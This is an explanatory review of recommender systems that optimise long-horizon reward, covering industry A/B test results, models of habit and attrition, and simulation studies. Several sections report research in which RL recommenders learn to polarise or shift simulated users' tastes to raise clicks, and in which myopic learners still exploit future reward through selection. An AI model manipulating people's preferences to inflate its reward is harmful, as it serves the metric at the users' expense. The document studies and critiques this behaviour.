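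The platform also checks whether planning ahead could help. It trains a model to predict the next state and the reward, then replaces one input at a time with its average and measures how much the predictions worsen. If replacing the action this way makes no difference, the system's choices don't seem to affect what happens next. If no part of the state both responds to actions and predicts reward, a bandit is enough.

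In the A/B test, the new policy at first matched the old system, then outperformed it as it retrained daily on data from its own users. Gauci and colleagues attribute this to critics overvaluing actions missing from the log, an error that a policy's own data can correct. They report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions but give no percentages. A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages improved daily, weekly and monthly measures without lowering the quality of notifications.

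### A Q-value against an immediate score

Most live tests change several things at once. A test by Ben Ayed and colleagues on 40 million users of a video service came closer than most to changing only the horizon.

They started with an existing model that predicts whether a person will save a video, watch it, watch it for at least ten seconds, hide it or leave. They also used it as their user simulator. A simulated user performed each action whose predicted probability passed a threshold, such as 0.5, and the session ended when the model predicted an exit. The reward was the predicted probability of a save.

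The Q-network began as a copy of the same model with a small extra layer, so at first it ranked videos by the immediate chance of a save. Training on simulated sessions then taught it to add the discounted chances of later saves. In the live test, the control group's system had the same goal and chose from the same kind of candidate set, but it ranked videos by the immediate chance alone.

| Change from the control | In the simulator | In the live test |
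|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +4.8% | +3.69% |
| Videos hidden | −2.5% | Not reported |

The simulator correctly predicted the direction of all three live changes, but it underestimated the increase in videos watched by a factor of three. In the live test, sessions with at least ten interactions rose by 4.71%, compared with 1.74% for sessions with at least one. People watched more videos, but saves per video watched fell by about 5%. This is what one would expect from a policy that gives up some immediate reward to keep the session going.

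The Q-network received extra training in the simulator, so a version trained there with γ = 0 would have been a better control. The control also ranked by saves alone, while production rankers usually combine several predictions, so the gain over a well-tuned ranker might be smaller. The researchers don't say how long the test ran, and they measured outcomes only up to the end of the session, so it is unknown whether people came back sooner.

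### Kuaishou's user–author system

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* describes a system with a much longer time horizon. Each step in its Markov decision process is a new interaction between the same viewer and creator. With γ = 0.9, the value used in its offline tests, the effective horizon is about ten interactions, which could take months.

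The state includes information about the viewer, the creator, their past interactions and the gap since the last one. The action a adjusts the ranking score of the creator's content:

final score = ranking score × (c + w × a)^b,

where engineers fix b, c and w. Separate critics estimate future clicks, substantial views, follows and gifts. Gifts, which viewers pay for during live streams, occur in only 0.01% of examples. The critics therefore share part of their network, so that the more common responses can help with the rare ones.

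Bootstrapping requires the next state, but the next interaction may be weeks away. Joining old log entries produced a matching pair of states only 47% of the time. The developers therefore trained another network to predict the next state from the current state, the action and the response.

A live-stream test on Kwai ran from July to October 2024, with more than 20 million users, or 20% of the total, in the test group. Revenue rose by 38.6% with the full system and 15.2% with a version that lacked the state predictor. The size of the full system's gain is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. The intervals also look unreliable. The developers say they used a method that normally puts the estimate in the middle of the interval, but a simpler version's gain of 11.9% has an interval from 5.5% to 32.3%.

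In the later test on Kuaishou's short videos, the system used a critic for watch time. Daily time in the app rose by 0.083%, alongside small gains in watch time and weekly retention. A retention gain of 0.02% is one person in 5,000, so a platform would need five billion users to gain even one million. The developers nevertheless write that such a gain on this scale reflects millions of additional active users.

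Detecting a gain this small takes a very large test. Suppose 80% of users return each week (an invented figure) and a 0.021% gain raises this to 80.017%. With a 20/80 split, the test would need about 140 million users in total for the difference to be twice its standard error, unless the platform used other data to reduce the noise. The control group did not have the adjustment, so the measured gain combines the effect of a longer horizon with that of a personalised boost for creators.

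### Published gains side by side

The table lists these results alongside the main live tests from earlier sections, with one or two measures for each, including retention or time spent where available.

| Deployment | Control | Length of test | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube candidate generator, Chen, Beutel and colleagues | Same generator without the top-K correction | 5 days | Watch time | +0.66% |
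| YouTube homepage, Ie and colleagues | Ranker using immediate engagement | 3 weeks | Time per session | Significant gain, no figure in the text |
| Facebook notifications, Gauci and colleagues | Filter based on predicted responses | Not given | Activity and meaningful interactions | Significant gain, no figure |
| Tencent short videos, Zhang, Qi and colleagues | One set of ranking weights for everyone | 1 month | Daily time in the app | +2.2% |
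| Kuaishou, two-stage method, Cai, Xue and colleagues | Usual ranking model | 1 day | Watch time | +0.38% |
| Kuaishou, return time, Cai, Liu and colleagues | Automated search for weights | 100 days | Next-day retention | +0.053% |
| Kuaishou, learned curves, Cao and colleagues | Earlier reinforcement learning system | 7 days | Daily watch time | +0.83% |
| Pinterest related pins, *Save, Revisit, Retain* | Ranker without the revisit prediction | About 2 months | Active users | +0.08% |
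| Pinterest home feed, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues | Ranker without the reward for deeper sessions | 3–4 weeks | Successful sessions, core users | +0.24% |
| Video service, Ben Ayed and colleagues | Ranking by immediate chance of a save | Not given | Videos watched; videos saved | +8.85%; +3.69% |
| Kwai live streams, user–author system | Ranking model without the adjustment | July–October 2024 | Revenue | +38.6% |
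| Kuaishou short videos, user–author system | Same feed without the adjustment | November–December 2024 | Weekly retention | +0.021% |

Gains in retention and active users are all below 0.1%, and most gains in viewing time are below 1%. These are much smaller than the gains in simulators, but they can be worth a lot of money on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. The largest gains come from tests with relatively weak controls or are in revenue, which depends on a small number of paying users.

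The companies that built these systems also ran the tests and chose what to publish. Outsiders can't rerun the tests, and papers mostly mention failures only in passing, such as the Tencent method that was too unstable to deploy. Underreporting failures matters because teams try many variants. If a team tests 20 changes that have no effect and accepts any gain that is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false gain.

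### What short tests miss

Many of the tests are too short to capture the effects they are meant to measure. A one-day test reveals almost nothing about retention, and three weeks is short for a policy meant to change habits over months. Short tests can understate or overstate a policy's gains. Facebook's policy performed about the same as its control at first, and the gains from rewarding return visits on Kuaishou jumped after day 80, so shorter tests would have understated both. Pinterest's first penalty for abandoned pins initially looked good overall, but retention later fell among less regular users.

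The gain measured in a live test may also change after a full launch because of the data the new policy trains on. A policy under test usually serves few users, 1.5% of traffic in the case of Pinterest's home feed. If it trains on the platform's whole log, nearly all the examples come from other recommenders, and few come from people who have spent months with the new policy. After launch, the gain could grow as the policy learns from its own data, or shrink as users reach states it has rarely seen. A shared log also lets the control model learn from whatever the test group explores. Chen, Beutel and colleagues avoided this by giving each model separate data.

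An A/B test also can't show how creators would respond if the whole platform adopted the new policy. Creators on Kuaishou have viewers in both groups, so they have little reason to adapt their videos to a policy that reaches only a fifth of the audience.

Finally, few of the tests show that a longer horizon caused their gains. The myopic method in the Tencent test, for example, also had a simpler network and a different training algorithm. The YouTube homepage test and the test by Ben Ayed and colleagues come closest, but both measured behavior within sessions. A cleaner experiment would give several groups the same network, data and reward, vary only γ, and follow the groups for months. None of the tests in the table did this.

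## When a longer horizon corrects a poor proxy

The live tests above measured use or revenue, not benefit. A system with a longer horizon still maximises use, but long-term use is arguably a better guide to benefit than a click. A misleading thumbnail gets the click, but a viewer who feels cheated becomes a little less likely to come back. A myopic recommender ignores the lost visits, while one that adds up rewards across visits counts them as a loss and can therefore learn to avoid the thumbnail without being given a definition of "misleading".

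Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose a visit brings 20 minutes of viewing, and 80% of users come back the next day while the rest leave for good. A clickbait video adds 2 minutes to today's visit and lowers the chance of a return to 75%. The lost future viewing is

0.05 × γ × 20 / (1 − 0.8γ) minutes,

which exceeds the 2 minutes gained once γ is above 0.77 per day. If only half as many people react, so that the chance of a return falls to 77.5%, γ has to be above 0.95. If it falls only to 79%, the video pays off at every γ. Even without discounting, it costs one minute and gains two.

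Whether a longer horizon corrects a poor proxy therefore also depends on how users behave. They have to notice that an item disappointed them, which is easier with clickbait than with an evening of mildly dull videos. They also have to be able to leave, and a person whose friends or customers are all on one service may keep opening it however poor the feed is. Finally, they have to return because of the value they received, since returns due to habit or free time aren't evidence of how good the recommendations were.

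### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model each user as having two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item just consumed and, with probability p, moves straight on to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and, when the impulsive self does not move on, whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

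The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of what the person could be doing elsewhere. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the impulsive self adds another p/(1 − p) that are worth nothing to it. So

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

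utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The person stays away if the utility would be negative. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, as with potato chips. The table uses v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

When a platform makes its feed harder to stop scrolling, a user's sessions get steadily longer until she suddenly quits altogether. The platform can't tell from session length that she was getting less out of each visit all along.

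A recommender that counts later visits would avoid the last row, because a user who has quit brings no reward. But it would choose p = 0.8, where sessions are longest and the user gains nothing. In this model, the threat of exit guarantees only that the app is no worse than the user's alternatives, so it protects her less when those alternatives are poorer.

Users' ability to leave has more effect when their alternatives differ. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look at how many people come as well as how long they stay. In one of their examples, q is 0.5, more moreish content is also somewhat more valuable (v = 1 + 0.7p), and W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across users. Their formulas give these results.

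| Moreishness p | Items per visitor | Share of users who come | Items per user, counting those who stay away | Average utility per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 100% | 2.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 92% | 2.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 62% | 2.18 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 4% | 0.24 | 0.00 |

A platform that measures only the sessions of people who show up would choose the last row or go beyond it. Total use, counting those who stay away, peaks at about p = 0.4, where average utility is only about 6% below its maximum. This is the clearest theoretical case for rewarding return visits, because the people with the best alternatives leave first, and their absence lowers total use long before everyone else would leave.

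The result assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit. A user who keeps expecting more than she gets will come back at levels of moreishness that the model predicts would drive her away.

Sessions can also get longer in ways that leave the user worse off, even without impulsive scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With p = 0 and W = 1, content with v = 3 and q = 0.5 gives 2 items and a utility of 4, while content with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 gives 5 items and a utility of 2.5. The user still comes to watch the longer series, so a return would not reveal the loss. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that content can be more engaging but give less utility only if it is more moreish, or if it holds people for longer with less value per item. Where nothing is very moreish and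 all items are about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best a platform can do for its users.

The paper suggests that a platform could find out which situation it is in by surveying people after sessions of different lengths or by inserting suggested breaks. A break gives the reflective self a chance to leave, so if many people leave as soon as one appears, they were probably staying on impulse. The paper is theoretical and does not test these methods on a real service.

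### Reading utility from the timing of returns

In that model a user either keeps coming or quits. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, found this all-or-nothing choice unsatisfactory and let the rate of visits rise and fall with experience instead. Their work, at Meta, uses a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The visit rate at time t is

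λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))],

where μ is a base rate and the sum runs over past visits at times t′. The number α₁ depends on how moreish that visit's items were for the user, and α₂ on how useful they were. Each is the expected number of further visits that the session triggers directly. The moreish effect fades faster (β₁ is larger than β₂), because Agarwal and colleagues assume that people get bored of content that only grips them in the moment.

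Take one purely moreish session and one purely useful one. Each triggers 0.4 extra visits in all, with β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0.1 per day. (The numbers are invented.)

| Extra visits triggered within | Moreish session | Useful session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 7 days | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 30 days | 0.40 | 0.38 |

A reward based on next-day retention would strongly favour the moreish session. Counting a month of visits nearly removes this error, but the moreish session still comes out slightly ahead. A longer horizon helps, but only the shape of the curve shows which session was useful. Agarwal and colleagues fit the moreish and useful effects separately for each user and prove that, under mild conditions, the two can be distinguished with enough data. The recommender then ranks items by the useful effect alone.

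On synthetic data, Agarwal and colleagues' method gave simulated users much more utility than optimising for engagement did. This result is a check on the method but provides little evidence about real people, because the data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes. The method also assumes that effects that fade slowly reflect utility. A checking habit that lasts for months without giving any pleasure would fade slowly and so be counted as utility, and Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave long-term addictive behaviour out of the model.

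### Burnout and departure

Other models describe how recommendations tire users or drive them away. In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022), how long a user stays depends on what the system recommends. Repeating the single best option is the best policy in an ordinary bandit problem, but here any policy that settles on one option can incur a loss that grows in proportion to the number of users.

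Suppose 60% of users like only dramas and 40% like only comedies. Each user sees up to ten items. She clicks and stays when shown a genre she likes, and leaves half the time when shown the other. Always showing dramas gets 0.6 × 10 = 6 clicks per user. Starting with a drama and switching to comedies after a miss gets 6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 9 = 7.8. The second policy does better because it uses a miss to infer the user's taste and accounts for the chance that she leaves. It serves more people's tastes, though its objective is still the number of clicks before they leave.

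*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) adds fatigue. A user's visit rate rises when the utility of what she consumes exceeds a natural rate of decay, and falls otherwise. On its own, this would mean that good recommendations increase visits indefinitely, so the model also includes the user's interest, which declines with extended consumption. The paper proposes suggesting breaks. A recommender optimized only for the current session would not do this, but one with a long enough horizon gains from letting the user rest. Breaks then benefit both the user and the platform, but only if overuse reduces later visits. The model doesn't fit a person who scrolls too much every night and returns every morning.

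### Overfamiliarity

Tastes can change more slowly still. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight explains a model he published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, in which people first enjoy a style more with exposure, as they learn to appreciate it, and then less as they tire of it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six plays of an unfamiliar genre bring enjoyment of 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 7, while six more plays of an old favourite bring 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3. The favourite's total is ahead by 10 to 3 after two plays and by 21 to 20 after five, and the new genre overtakes it only on the sixth. Knight argues that platforms run tests for weeks or months, while tastes develop over years or decades.

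The model contains two kinds of recommender that fail for different reasons. One accounts for how familiarity changes enjoyment but plans over too short a horizon, so a longer horizon is the right fix. The other treats engagement as a fixed measure of quality and ignores the effect of its own past choices. Its predictions can become very accurate because its recommendations keep recreating the conditions that make them true. According to *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026), such a system eventually stops exploring. It may also alternate between a good item that users are tired of and a mediocre one, and never learn that users would enjoy the first again after a break.

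Raising γ would not help the second recommender unless its state also recorded how often the user had already heard the style. Knight also found that a moderate amount of prediction error improved listeners' long-run welfare, because mistakes give listeners a break from their favourites and introduce new material, but too much error made things worse. A platform could get the same benefit by exploring deliberately.

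All these results come from equations and 1,000 simulated trials, with no real listeners. The closest field results concern variety. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reported a randomised experiment at Spotify in which personalised recommendations increased engagement but narrowed the range of what each person consumed. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reported an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users in which better recommendations raised engagement and moved plays from a few hits to more moderately popular titles. The findings are compatible because the first concerns variety within each person's listening and the second concerns how plays are spread across the catalogue.

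Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, adds that a new podcast recommender at Spotify increased listening outside people's habits by up to 5.4% and discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. These are the company's own figures, and the tests didn't examine overfamiliarity. The results show that platforms can get people to try more things, the first step in Knight's argument. The later steps, that people come to love the new material and are better off for it, remain untested.

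### A year of fewer notifications

An experiment at Facebook is the most direct field evidence that a longer view can reverse a decision. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes the company's data scientists, who tested sending people only a few notifications. They faced a trade-off between satisfaction and use of the app, but suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use it more, so they ran the experiment for a year. Use gradually recovered, and by the end people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more than before the change. The team attributes this to less disruption, which led people to open the app on their own. The account gives the direction of the changes in satisfaction and use but not their size.

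Suppose that sending fewer notifications makes usage 1% lower than the control group's for 200 days and 1% higher from then on. A system that discounts by the day would prefer fewer notifications only if γ²⁰⁰ is above one half, which requires a γ of at least 0.9965, or an effective horizon of about 290 days. Kuaishou's return-time system looks about 20 sessions ahead, and even a test as long as its 100-day one would wrongly favor more notifications in this example. At Facebook, people discovered the long-term benefit of fewer notifications by leaving an experiment running, not by using a learning algorithm that planned for it.

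This experiment is better evidence of benefit than most, because satisfaction rose along with use. But satisfaction with an app is a narrow measure, and the result may not carry over from interruptions, which people notice and resent, to a feed that they enjoy while using it.

Two changes at Instagram support the same conclusion, though with weaker measures. Meta (2022) describes a model that selects notifications by how much they affect what a person does, rather than by how likely the person is to click. It substantially cut the number sent with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes penalties for repetitive notifications, which reduced the daily volume and raised the click rate. A higher click rate is partly automatic when a system sends fewer notifications. If ten notifications get one click and the platform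 drops five that nobody opens, the rate doubles although the number of clicks is the same. People probably welcome fewer interruptions, but these results establish only that the reduction did the platform little harm.

### Quality and retention

If the exit argument is right, poor content should drive users away even when it gets clicks. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) reports that it typically does. The posts with the highest predicted engagement often score badly on objective measures of quality, because they include clickbait, spam and scams. Such content tends to hurt retention, so platforms add proxies for quality to their ranking formulas. The essay argues that platforms choose retention when it conflicts with engagement. Pinterest's penalty for pins that people open and immediately abandon follows a similar logic.

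The same essay reports that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return more and spend more time than people with chronological feeds. Both findings can be true, because ranking by engagement may be better than not ranking and still go wrong for the posts at the very top. But this comparison measures how much people use the feeds, so it doesn't show whether they benefit.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) draws on a day-long workshop where 18 people from industry and academia, including staff from seven large platforms, debated 20 draft propositions. The participants believed that signals other than engagement have much unrealised potential and can improve outcomes for platforms and society. They also saw serious obstacles, including scarce or poor data and complicated trade-offs. These are the judgements of people with hands-on experience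 of ranking systems, and outsiders can't check many of their experiments.

Retention can be a proxy for quality only where users can judge quality themselves. Readers soon learn that a headline oversold its article, and scam victims find out after they have been harmed. But a reader who believes a false story has no reason to feel disappointed and may well come back for more. A longer horizon does not penalize a recommender for showing that story, so platforms that want to demote it need a separate signal, such as a fact-checker's rating.

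## When a longer horizon makes a poor proxy worse

A longer horizon corrects a poor proxy when disappointed users leave and satisfied ones come back. If people return for other reasons, such as habit, a system that counts more of their returns can drift further from what is good for them. A system that plans ahead can also increase its reward by making its users easier to engage. And because later rewards are harder to predict, the learner has more prediction errors to exploit.

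### Returning out of habit

Consider again the feed with items A and B, and add an item C. It gives a reward of only 0.6, but the user continues with probability 0.98, purely out of habit. Suppose also that, compared with whatever else she would be doing, each A leaves the user better off by 0.2, each B by 0.4, and each C worse off by 0.1. The platform sees the rewards but not these benefits. (All the numbers are invented.)

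| | Always A | Always B | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the platform, γ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| γ = 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| γ = 0.7 | 1.54 | 2.16 | 1.91 |
| γ = 0.9 | 1.82 | 4.21 | 5.08 |
| γ = 0.99 | 1.98 | 7.34 | 20.13 |
| Average number of items consumed | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Total benefit to the user | +0.4 | +4.0 | −5.0 |

A is optimal when γ is below 0.4, B when it is between 0.4 and about 0.82, and C when it is higher. Lengthening the horizon first raises the user's benefit from 0.4 to 4 and then lowers it to −5, although the reward for each item never changes.

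The upper threshold depends on how strong the habit is. If users continued after C with probability 0.95, C would win only when γ was above 0.91. If that probability were below 0.925, C would not win at any γ. A designer can't tell from the log whether a given γ is too high, because the log records that users continued but not why.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) uses an experiment and a model of behaviour to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, and finds that people are partly unaware of these problems. This weakens the exit argument, which depends on users being able to tell what a visit is worth to them.

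Users' existing habits also distort estimates of an item's effect. Suppose 90% of habitual users and 50% of the others return the next day, whatever they see. If 80% of the people who saw C were habitual and only 20% of those who saw B, then 82% of C's viewers return and 58% of B's. A model that ignores habit would wrongly attribute the 24-point difference to C. Kuaishou's return-time system and ResAct reduce this error by comparing each return with a prediction or with the person's own past. But neither correction penalises an item that creates a new habit. If someone who used to come back every three days starts coming back every three hours, both systems treat the change as a success.

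### Gaining by changing the user

Suppose a recommendation lowers the immediate reward by c but raises the reward of every later step by d, because it makes the user's tastes easier to satisfy. In a session with no fixed end, this pays if

c < d × γ / (1 − γ).

The multiplier on d is 0 for a myopic system, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Suppose a video is 10 percentage points less likely to get a click than the best alternative but raises the chance of every later click by half a percentage point. Showing it reduces expected discounted clicks at γ = 0.9 and clearly increases them at γ = 0.99. The formula gives the same result whether later clicks increase because the video taught the user to enjoy jazz or because it made him angrier about politics.

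Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analysed this incentive with a causal influence diagram, a chart whose arrows show which variables affect which. In their diagram, a recommendation affects the user's hidden opinions, which affect her later clicks and the rewards for them. A system that counts those later rewards can raise them by influencing her opinions, which they call user tampering. With γ at 0, later rewards don't count, so the incentive disappears. They stress that the diagram shows only that a system could learn to tamper, and that a given system may never do so.

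To see whether one would, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The reward was 1 for a click, and γ was 0.999. Each of the five simulated users started with a set chance of clicking on posts from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, started at 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for the others. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side was multiplied by a random factor that averaged more than 1, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on research by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

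The Q-learning recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. By the second half they were more left-wing, and it showed them left-wing posts. For right-wing users, it did the same with left and right swapped. It showed centrist posts to the centrist user, whom posts could not polarise. It followed the same pattern with four users it had not been trained on.

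With an invented polarisation factor of 1.1, seven right-wing posts raise the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. The recommender loses about 2.1 expected clicks while showing them, because she clicks on each with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4. Every left-wing post afterwards brings 0.35 extra clicks on average, so six of them make up the loss. With discounting, showing the right-wing posts first increases total discounted clicks over the 30 recommendations only if γ is above about 0.9.

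A crude rival policy chose sources at random for the first ten posts, then kept to whichever had received the most clicks per post. It got about as much reward as the learned policy, so a platform could hardly tell the two apart by reward alone. Yet when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system several times, it polarised people every time. The result depends on the rule they built in, and they say their simulation is far simpler than a real platform. They also tested only one γ, so the experiment doesn't show how the behaviour varies with the horizon.

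### The same users with a short and a long horizon

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared horizons in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. In their simulation, each user's taste and each item are directions on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an unrelated item. Users start with tastes near 130° and gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers made choices more predictable near 80° and, especially, near 270°, so users with those tastes are easier to serve.

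With random recommendations, tastes drifted mostly towards one of these two spots. A recommender with γ = 0.99 drove nearly everyone to the other, where engagement could be higher. The myopic recommender (γ = 0) pushed people towards that spot too, but less strongly.

To measure the shift, Carroll and colleagues scored the items people chose separately against their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The last two columns are for recommenders trained with a penalty, described below.

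| Match between chosen items and | γ = 0 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0 with penalty | γ = 0.99 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but by the users' original standards, the items were no better than unrelated ones. Engagement alone would make this look like an improvement, because it always reflects users' current tastes, which the system has just helped to form.

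Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a planner would act on the incentive, and that this may not happen in real settings. Earlier experiments they cite found that what people see can affect their moods, beliefs and preferences. But in 2022 they wrote that no one had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate people in practice. The live tests of long-horizon recommenders described earlier don't settle the question, since they tracked use and revenue. A test could address it by asking people what they want to see, once before the experiment and again months later, in groups whose recommenders differ only in γ.

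### Why setting γ to 0 may not make a system myopic

Other parts of the training process can bring back the incentive to change users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a game where an agent plays against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so cooperation increases the discounted return only if γ is above 0.5. An agent trained with γ = 0 should never learn to cooperate, so if it does, training has led it to act on future rewards that γ = 0 was meant to exclude.

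Agents trained with REINFORCE alone passed this test. Q-learning with γ = 0 failed it in three of five runs, and the failing agents cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate right after cooperating, when the reward is higher, so Q-learning credits the current action with a reward that the previous one produced. A myopic recommender trained on its own log could make a similar mistake by crediting today's video with a click due in large part to yesterday's.

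The failures became common when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Each learner still had γ = 0, but selection favoured learners whose earlier choices had made their current situation easier. Larger populations and more frequent selection made failures more likely.

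They then built a simulated news service with several types of user. Showing someone an article always increased that person's interest in its topic, and people used the service more if they liked the top article. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks, with no long-term reward. In 20 trials, adding an outer loop that selected among 20 learners every ten steps improved accuracy and made users' interests drift faster and further. Among recommenders that predicted at least 60% of clicks correctly, those trained with the loop produced more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below 60%, those trained with the loop produced less drift, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders can exploit the effect.

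Platforms also have outer loops, in which engineers run A/B tests and keep the version with the better results, or automated searches choose ranking weights the same way. Judging versions by a month of use selects for whatever raises use over that month, even if every model in the system predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues didn't study such tests, so this is an inference from their result. It implies that a platform can't determine the horizon of its whole process from one model's γ.

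### Distant rewards and prediction errors

A longer horizon can do harm even if no item creates a habit or changes anyone's tastes, because the system has to choose items by their predicted distant reward. Picking the item with the highest prediction favours items whose reward is overestimated, as it does with critics trained on logs. The less accurate the predictions, the more of the chosen item's apparent advantage is error.

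As an invented example, suppose the true long-term values of 1,000 items have a standard deviation of 1. A short-horizon model predicts its target with errors of 0.5, and a long-horizon model predicts its own with errors of 3. The short-horizon model's top item appears to be 3.6 better than average but is really 2.9 better, as measured by the short-horizon target. The long-horizon model's top item appears to be 10.2 better but is really only 1.0 better.

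The long-horizon target might still be the better proxy. Suppose its correlation with users' benefit is 0.6, while the short-horizon target's is only 0.3. The correlation between a model's predictions and its target is 0.89 for the short horizon and 0.32 for the long one. If the prediction errors are uncorrelated with benefit, the correlation between predictions and benefit is the product of the two, which is 0.27 for the short horizon and 0.19 for the long one. The short-horizon system then benefits its users more, despite its worse target. A longer horizon helps only if it improves the target by more than it worsens the predictions.

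Random errors like these waste much of the possible gain, but systematic errors can do more harm. If the model overrates one kind of item, such as videos that mostly habitual users watch, training moves the whole feed towards that kind. More of the same data won't correct this, because the error comes from who watched. In OneRec, predicted and real gains diverged even though the reward covered only the next video. Errors in a reward that covers the next month would take longer to notice, because the platform would have to wait a month to compare the prediction with the outcome.

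### The dispute over YouTube's system

This debate reached the public in June 2019 through coverage of YouTube's REINFORCE recommender. In the New York Times article *The Making of a YouTube Radical*, Roose (2019) described how Caleb Cain, a college dropout, found his way on YouTube into conspiracy theories, misogyny and racism. The article called YouTube's new algorithm "a kind of long-term addiction machine", a phrase repeated in The American Conservative's *Down, Down, Down the YouTube Rabbit Hole*. The article also reported a conference remark by Minmin Chen, first author of the paper on the REINFORCE system. According to the New Statesman, she said the algorithm could "lead the users towards a different state, versus recommending content that is familiar".

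*Shocking YouTube Defense Makes No Sense* (Hmm Daily, 2019) quotes the same article, in which YouTube officials denied that the recommendation algorithm steered users to more extreme content. Their denial leaves open whether the system made people watch more than they wanted to.

The published design gives some support to each side. The system summed rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so it was "long-term" only compared with a click. A shift in someone's politics over months would fall outside that horizon, and the system would be rewarded only for the effects that appeared the same day. Chen's "different state" may also sound more sinister than it was. In a Markov decision process, a user enters a new state after every video, and Chen was contrasting this with recommending what people already know.

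On the other hand, a reward of watch time over several hours does favour a video that starts a long binge, whether or not the viewer is glad of it the next morning. "Moreish" describes this better than "addictive", but nothing in the reward separated a good evening from a compulsive one. Neither the live tests nor Cain's story can settle the matter. The tests reported only viewing and never varied the horizon, while Cain's story is one person's history, and the same recommendations might have affected others differently.

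### Shorter horizons

The simplest remedy is to shorten the horizon. In the three-item example, any γ between 0.4 and 0.82 selects B, the best feed for the user. But the designer can't find this range from the rewards, which grow with γ for every item. Setting γ to 0 brings back A, along with the clickbait that a longer horizon would penalise.

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise that uses separate models for the different people affected by a recommendation. The models for creators and society could plan ahead, while the model for the user's engagement would not. This removes the reward for changing the user's opinions to get more clicks. It also removes the penalty for disappointing a user who then stays away the next week, unless another model counts that loss.

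Shortening the horizon removes an incentive to change people, but a myopic recommender can still change them. An accurate one shows people more of what they like, and if exposure strengthens liking, their tastes narrow. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the items people chose under the myopic recommender scored 1.99 when judged by their starting tastes, compared with 6.21 under the long-horizon recommender with a penalty.

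### Penalties for changing the user

Carroll and colleagues' penalty works by adding the two other scores to the reward:

reward = match with current tastes + match with starting tastes + match with tastes under random recommendations.

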